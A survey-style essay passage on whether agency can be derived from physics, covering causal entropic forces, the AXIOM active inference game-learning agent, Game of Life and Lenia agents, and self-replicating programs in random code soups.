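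Separating the branches also clarifies which claims an experiment can test. Finding that people make inconsistent choices counts against a theory of how they choose, but does not refute a theory of how they ought to choose, even if both theories use the same mathematics. The free energy principle is hard to classify partly because its supporters present it as a mathematical construct and also use it to explain what animals do.

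### Which claim each position denies

The positions differ more on what a theory of agents could achieve than on whether agents exist. The table sorts the positions by the three claims.

| Position | Measurability | General laws | Derivation from physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newell and Simon | Accept | Accept, as qualitative laws | Take no side |
| Ngo in 2018 | Accepts, for everyday use | Doubts any simple, exact theory | Takes no side |
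| Kosoy | Accepts | Accepts | Denies in effect, as she considers rationality more fundamental |
| Demski | Accepts | Accepts, as approximate laws | Takes no side |
| Altair | Accepts | Expects them | Does not rely on it |
| Altair's anonymous critic | Wants measurements first | Considers them unsupported | Takes no side |
| Davidson | Only by an interpreter's standards | Denies strict laws | Denies |

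*A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) treats agency as a way of modelling things rather than a property they have, and it does not fit neatly into any row. On this view, crediting a system with memory or goals is a form of compression that people choose because it predicts well in a particular context. The view denies that agency is a physical kind, but it leaves plenty for a science to discover, because which models predict which systems is a matter of fact.

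Ngo's position has changed the most. In a 2025 comment on Altair's essay, he wrote that he now endorses something very close to the realism he had once criticised, and that researchers should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. He also approved of a suggestion by another commenter, Kaarel, that there may be no single theory of agents to wait for. Kaarel described a broad existing field of "thinking-studies" that includes Turing's work on computation, Darwin's on evolution and Noam Chomsky's on grammar. Ngo would call this field the study of intelligent agency and add game theory.

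Almost nobody in this dispute defends the derivation claim, and most who do start from physics, as Friston does. Those who want to study agents by pure mathematics have a reason to reject it, because they expect their theorems to hold whatever agents are made of. They disagree with the critics about the law claim, which a theorem alone cannot settle. Settling it would take a statement about several kinds of agent, made before anyone has checked it, that could turn out to be false of some of them.

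## Building agents from physical principles

Another way to test whether a principle can produce an agent is to build one from it. A working artificial agent shows that the principle is sufficient, together with whatever else its builders put in, but not that natural agents use the same principle. Similarly, a pendulum clock and a plant that opens its leaves by day both keep a 24-hour rhythm, but the clock doesn't show that plants contain pendulums. One advantage of construction over observation is that builders can remove one ingredient at a time and see whether the agent still works.

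Some researchers give a system a physical quantity to maximise, some build agents using active inference, and some set up an artificial physics and look for agents in it. In every case, the value of the result depends on how much the researchers supplied by hand.

### A force towards open futures

A stretched rubber band pulls back mainly because its long molecules have more ways of being crumpled than of being straight. Physicists call this an entropic force. Freer and Wissner-Gross (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, proposed a version that looks ahead:

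F(x₀) = T_c ∇S_c(x₀, τ)

Here S_c is the entropy of the paths the system could take from the state x₀ over the next τ seconds. The force points in the direction in which this entropy increases fastest, towards states from which the system's possible paths are more varied, and T_c sets the force's strength.

Suppose a walker in a corridor of five squares must step left or right each time. The walker has four two-step paths from the middle square, three from a square next to an end, and two from an end square. If all the paths from a square are equally likely, their entropy is 2, 1.58 and 1 bits respectively, so the force points towards the middle. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) treats the principle as a statement about an observer's ignorance instead. Two of the three paths from a square next to an end begin with a step towards the middle, so an observer who considers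 the three equally likely will expect that step with probability 2/3.

Freer and Wissner-Gross simulated several systems with this force. According to Physics Today's *Simulated entropic force shows behavior analogous to intelligence*, a particle in a box moved to the centre, and a pendulum on a sliding pivot swung up and stayed upside down. Keeping the pendulum up preserves more possible futures than letting it fall. In the tool-use demonstration, a large disk that could not enter a tube knocked a small disk into it, which freed another disk trapped inside. The large disk then had one more object to push around, and so more possible futures. In another simulation, two disks worked together to bring a third within reach.

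Wissner-Gross told Inside Science that the method "does not require the explicit specification of a goal". The researchers did not program the pendulum to stand up, but they chose how far ahead to consider possible paths, how strong the force was and which objects it acted on, and they designed the tube and disks. The program also needed an accurate model of the physics to calculate the future paths. A contributor to *Causal entropic forces*, a discussion on the website LessWrong, objected that people only labelled the disks "hand", "tool" and "food" after seeing where they went. The objection is fair for "food", since nothing in the simulation eats, but the large disk did free the trapped one, regardless of the labels.

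No known physical process exerts the causal entropic force on real pendulums, which fall when left upright. To keep one upright, an engineer would have to install a motor and a computer that calculates the force. Causal entropic forcing is therefore a method for designing a controller, and its success does not show that agency follows from the laws of physics. The method is also poorly suited to many goals, because reaching a goal often means giving up options.

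Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, objected that the formula should not produce the simplest of these behaviours. The entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies of its steps. If random knocks are equally strong everywhere, each step adds the same amount. For example, ten steps, each decided by a die throw, have a path entropy of 25.8 bits wherever the walker starts. The slope of the entropy is then zero, so the force is also zero. In the corridor, the entropy varied because a wall removed one of the walker's options, but in the simulations, objects bounce elastically off walls, which reflects their paths without making them less varied.

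Kappen's argument divides time into steps, which can be arbitrarily short, but in continuous time the path entropy is infinite. One can replace it with a comparison between the system and some reference dynamics, but Kappen pointed out that Freer and Wissner-Gross had not specified any. He allowed that ignoring some of the moving parts in the calculation might explain the tool-use and cooperation results, but he didn't think it could explain the box or pendulum results. Since the simulated pendulum did stand up, the program must have been following something that varied with the pendulum's position, but if Kappen is right, the published formula does not describe it.

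### An agent that learns games by active inference

Active inference, the family of agent models built on the free energy principle, has produced a more practical system. Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues (2025), in *AXIOM*, describe a program that learns simple video games from the images on the screen. The lead researchers work at VERSES, a company that develops active inference software, and the team also designed the games. AXIOM has four parts:

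- One part assigns each pixel to an object with a position, a colour and a size.
- One part sorts the objects into types by colour and shape.
- One part keeps a library of simple motions, such as a ball in free flight or a paddle moving left.
- One part predicts rewards and each object's next motion from its type, the nearest other object and the player's action.

Each part groups its data into clusters and adds a new cluster when no existing one explains an observation well enough. Every 500 frames, AXIOM tries merging clusters in the part that predicts rewards and motions. For example, if it has lost points when the ball reached the bottom of the screen in several different places, it can merge these cases and learn that the ball reaching the bottom edge anywhere loses a point. To choose an action, it simulates many possible sequences of moves and picks the one with the best combination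 of expected reward and information gain, which is how much it would learn about the game from those moves.

Heins and colleagues compared AXIOM with two reinforcement-learning programs, which learn by trial and error with neural networks. BBF learns which actions lead to reward without modelling the game, while DreamerV3 learns a model of the game and practises inside it. Each program had 10,000 steps to learn each of ten games. The table gives the average total reward over ten runs.

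| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 |

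AXIOM beat both BBF and DreamerV3 on six games, though its leads over DreamerV3 on Bounce and Impact were small compared with the variation between runs. It did worse than both on Cross and Drive, although Heins and colleagues write that it at least matched them in every game. AXIOM was also smaller, with at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with about 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. With more than 10,000 steps, BBF and DreamerV3 improved on the games they had failed to learn.

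The last column is the most informative about active inference, because information gain is the part of AXIOM's planning that an ordinary reward-maximising agent lacks. Removing it raised the average score in eight of the ten games. Heins and colleagues explain that curiosity leads the agent to informative places where it loses points. Exploration might still improve scores over a longer period. Merging clusters mattered much more in some games. Without it, the score fell from 190 to 45 on Gold and from 206 to 48 on Hunt.

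AXIOM learns by minimising variational free energy, a method that can work whether or not Friston's derivation from physics is correct. A more likely reason for AXIOM's success is that its designers built in some facts about everyday physics: the world consists of objects, which mostly move smoothly and affect each other only when they are close. When the designers also fixed the distance at which objects interact, tuning it for each game, the average score rose in nine of the ten games. Heins and colleagues acknowledge that they engineered these assumptions by hand and hope later systems will learn them from data. The same team also designed the games, which suit the assumptions. It has published the games and the code, so other researchers can repeat the comparison and try AXIOM on games that suit it less well.

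### A machine that redraws the Game of Life

AXIOM's designers decided in advance which part of the system was the agent, but a cellular automaton can be studied without making that choice. The Game of Life, for example, contains gliders, and Flint (2021), in *Agency in Conway’s Game of Life*, asked whether it could also contain something much more powerful. Suppose someone can set the cells in a small corner of a huge grid, and all the other cells start at random. Flint asked whether that person could choose a pattern that would eventually turn the whole grid into a giant smiley face for at least 99 per cent of random surroundings.

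Flint suggested that any pattern that could reliably control so large a region would have to perceive, think and act in a way that people would recognise as AI. A single counterexample could refute this claim, although people might disagree about whether a particular pattern was "recognisably AI-like".

People have built working computers in the Game of Life, so an AI program could in principle run there. The main obstacle is the computer's surroundings. A random region soon settles into "ash", small patterns that stay still or repeat, and almost any stray live cell can break a computer in Life. Oscar Cunningham, one of Flint's readers, tried to clear a path through some ash by firing gliders at it along twenty adjacent lanes, but this produced a "stalagmite" of ash. Later in 2021, another reader, Dave Greene, reported progress suggesting that ash could probably be cleared reliably, though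 nobody had proved it.

Rival agents are much less likely to be a problem. A particular pattern of n cells appears about A/2ⁿ times in a random grid of A cells, so a random grid of 10^120 cells should contain any given pattern of up to 398 cells, roughly a 20-by-20 square. Cunningham thought a pattern of that size was almost certainly too small to do anything clever.

The commenter itaibn0 objected to Flint's hypothesis that if ash is much the same everywhere, one fixed routine might clear all of it. The pattern that carried out the routine would need very little intelligence, even though inventing the routine might take a great deal. Flint replied that he would then want to know what makes our universe different, since he doubts that an unintelligent machine could rearrange it.

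The AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that our physics, unlike the Game of Life, conserves energy and is reversible. In the Game of Life, a lone live cell and an empty patch both become an empty patch, so disorder can disappear. The basic laws of our physics never merge two exact states like this, so an agent that turns an unknown region into a known picture has to move the disorder elsewhere, which requires fuel. Cunningham suggested studying Critters, a reversible cellular automaton, and noted that a self-replicator there would need a source of food. Flint's question about control might therefore have different answers in Critters and the Game of Life, and the difference would show which features of physics matter to it.

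### Creatures found by search

In *What Can We Learn about Engineering & Innovation from Half a Century of the Game of Life*, Wolfram describes the technology built in the Game of Life as a mixture of what people find by searching and what they invent deliberately. Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search*, automated the search in Lenia, a smoother relative of the Game of Life in which cells can be partly live. Each cell's value rises or falls depending on a weighted average of the cells around it. Adjustable numbers determine the weights and how the value responds to the average, so changing these numbers changes Lenia's artificial laws of physics.

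The search picks a target position and runs the world for 50 steps. It compares the final state with a disk at the target, then adjusts both the laws and the starting pattern to reduce the difference, using gradient descent, which is also used to train neural networks. It keeps the results as starting points for more distant targets, some in an area with randomly placed obstacles.

In ten guided searches, Hamon and colleagues obtained 1,600 combinations of laws and starting patterns. Of these, 486 produced creatures that moved and held together, and 261 of those creatures survived more than 95 per cent of a set of obstacle tests. A random search using the same amount of computing tried 117,000 combinations and found only 30 moving creatures, 20 of which met the same standard. The guided search therefore found about 16 times as many moving creatures. Comparing success rates would exaggerate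 this advantage, because each of the 1,600 combinations took many trial runs to find.

The creatures have no brain or separate sense organs. When an obstacle deforms a creature's edge, the same local rule that holds its body together repairs the damage and can turn it in another direction. Unlike gliders in the Game of Life, which usually do not survive collisions, the best Lenia creatures survived fields of up to 48 obstacles, random noise and changes of scale that were not part of the search, although fast-moving obstacles often destroyed them. Some also stayed separate when placed together, and others reproduced, which was not a goal of the search.

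The experiment shows that simple local laws are enough to produce a body that responds to touch and repairs itself. But Hamon and colleagues supplied the obstacles, the targets, the measure of success and the criteria for which patterns counted as agents. The search also adjusted the laws of physics to suit the creature, whereas real organisms live under fixed laws.

### Replicators from random code

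Unlike Hamon and colleagues, who selected patterns for moving, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) did not select for anything in *Computational Life*. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 strings, each made of 64 random characters. In their programming language, ten of the 256 possible characters are instructions, such as "copy a character" or "go back to the start of the loop". In each round, or epoch, the computer joins strings in random pairs, runs each pair as one program and then separates the two halves. A string can overwrite itself or its partner while it runs. If one happens to copy itself over its partner, both copies can do the same to other strings, and copies may soon fill the soup.

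One replicator that arose copies itself backwards. It still works because its instructions form a palindrome. The researchers detected takeovers by compressing the whole soup, since many copies of one string compress much better than random characters. In 1,000 runs of 16,000 epochs, replicators took over 40 per cent of the time. The researchers then compared these with other sets of 1,000 runs:

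- When they stopped after 128 epochs, replicators took over in only 3 runs.
- When they added a handwritten replicator at the start and again stopped after 128 epochs, replicators took over in 22 per cent of runs.
- When they removed random mutations and used a fixed sequence of pairings for 16,000 epochs, replicators took over in about half of the runs.

The short runs show that replicators present by chance at the start explain few of the takeovers. If 22 per cent of initial replicators take over, the three takeovers suggest that only about 14 of the 1,000 soups started with one. The takeovers did not require mutation either. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs rewrite themselves and each other.

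Two years later, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), a team including some of the same researchers, revised that conclusion in *BFF*. They used a test that can recognise a single replicator before it takes over. It runs a string with random partners through several generations and checks how much of the string survives. The soup produced its first replicator after an average of about 5 million tested strings, compared with 29 million for strings of completely random characters. But when half of the random characters were instructions, the average fell to 450,000, and making the character with value 64 more common reduced it further to 94,000. That character helps a program start copying at the same place in both strings.

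So a well-chosen random process finds replicators much faster than programs that rewrite each other do. Knierim and colleagues also ran the soup while blocking the copying steps that combine pieces of code into longer ones. Replicators still appeared, but they did not take over. Interaction between programs is therefore necessary for replicators to spread, but not for them to appear. The earlier experiment could not show this because it detected replicators only once they had spread.

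Whether replicators appear also depends heavily on the programming language. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) points out that the soup relies on a fixed interpreter, the program that carries out the instructions. The language already had an instruction for copying, so that ability did not have to emerge from scratch. In a variant of Forth, a single character can copy itself, and replicators took over almost every soup within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, whose only instruction subtracts one number from another and may then jump to another instruction, none appeared after billions of program runs.

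Replicators can exist in SUBLEQ, and they spread quickly when researchers put one in. The shortest that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write has 60 characters, or 25 in a modified version of the language. A particular string of 25 characters would turn up about once in 10^60 random attempts, so waiting for a replicator to appear by chance may be hopeless, although many other strings might also replicate. The researchers hope SUBLEQ will help them find a theory that predicts which languages allow replicators to arise. Such a theory could be tested on new languages, which makes it a promising candidate for a general law, although the law would be about replicators rather than agents.

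The replicators are not yet agents. They copy themselves over whatever they meet, and the experiments don't show that they sense their partners or adjust to them. They meet Kauffman's requirement that an agent reproduce, but not his requirement that it perform a work cycle, because the soup has no energy. However, natural selection can begin once imperfect copies compete for space, and on Earth it produced all the agents that biologists study.

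### Steam engines and trained networks

None of these systems comes close to the abilities of today's best AI agents, which developers make by training neural networks on enormous amounts of data. A typical agent is a language model connected to tools, a memory and planning software. Training is the main method even for robots, which have to deal with physics directly. *Physical AI* (2026), a long survey from the Shanghai AI Laboratory of machines that act in the physical world, covers models trained on large collections of data, reinforcement learning and learned world models. Robotics also uses the physics of motion and forces, along with control theory, which owes much to cybernetics. Engineers need all of this to make a robot walk, but they can use it without a physical theory of what an agent is.

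One explanation is that no such theory is necessary. Engineers can train a network on a task until it does well, without designing how it works as an agent. The successes described above fit this view quite well. Hamon and colleagues found their creatures with machine learning tools, and AXIOM usually did better without the term that encouraged exploration.

Another explanation is that engineering came first, as it did with steam. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, and James Watt greatly improved the design in the 1760s. The physicist Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines only in 1824, and others developed it into thermodynamics around 1850. Carnot's work led to a limit on the efficiency of every heat engine:

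maximum efficiency = 1 − T_cold / T_hot

where the temperatures are in kelvin. An engine that runs between steam at 100°C and a condenser at 40°C can turn at most 16 per cent of its heat into work, whatever its design. Watt's engines managed a few per cent. The formula told engineers how much room for improvement remained and that hotter steam would raise the limit, which no amount of tinkering with one engine could have established for all of them.

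The comparison with steam engines shows that engineers can succeed before a theory exists, but not that a theory will follow. People have made cheese for thousands of years without finding a law of cheesemaking as simple as Carnot's. Steam engineers also had an agreed measure of success, which builders of agents lack. Long before Carnot, they could measure how much water an engine lifted for each bushel of coal. The proposed measures of agency still give different results for a thermostat.

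The steam-engine view would become more convincing if engineers learned something new about trained networks from a theory. Researchers have made a small start by using computational mechanics, which began in physics, to work out where to look for belief states in transformers. But that discovery is about how networks predict, and nobody has yet derived a limit on trained agents as useful as Carnot's limit on engines.

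Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, argue that the concept of an agent may be limiting engineers. A language model transforms large tables of numbers, and they believe that saying it has beliefs or plans adds nothing to the mathematics. They think this way of talking leads designers to imitate vague human mental states, and to divide systems into separate modules for sensing and perceiving because people naturally see the world as bounded objects. They would rather explore intelligence that is spread across networks or comes from the physical properties of materials.

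Both work at the Active Inference Institute, but they criticise active inference because spelling out an agent's beliefs and preferences can take more computing than learning good actions directly. AXIOM's curiosity usually lowered its score, as they might have expected. But AXIOM also divides the world into bounded objects, a habit they distrust, and it learned several games faster than programs that do not. They are right that describing a network in terms of goals adds nothing to its mathematics, but such a description can still help an observer predict what the network will do, as it can with a chess program. The best support for their argument would be for a system designed without the concept of an agent to outperform systems designed with it.

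Other researchers want to study agency by starting from living things. The Templeton Foundation describes a plan for a Virtual Institute for the Physics of Agentic Intelligence, which would bring together physicists, philosophers, biologists and others. Its central question is how the capacity to act on one's own needs and goals gives rise to intelligence. The researchers plan to clarify concepts such as autonomy, build mathematical models of systems that maintain themselves, and analyse how agents use information that helps them stay alive. They say that AI systems can solve complex tasks but lack the purposefulness of organisms.

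Engineers could test the claim that intelligence grows out of an organism's own needs, for example by training two robots with the same learning method but giving one a permanent power supply and making the other find its own. If the second robot learned to cope better with unfamiliar surroundings, and its extra practice at finding power did not explain the difference, engineers would have a reason to build needs into their machines.
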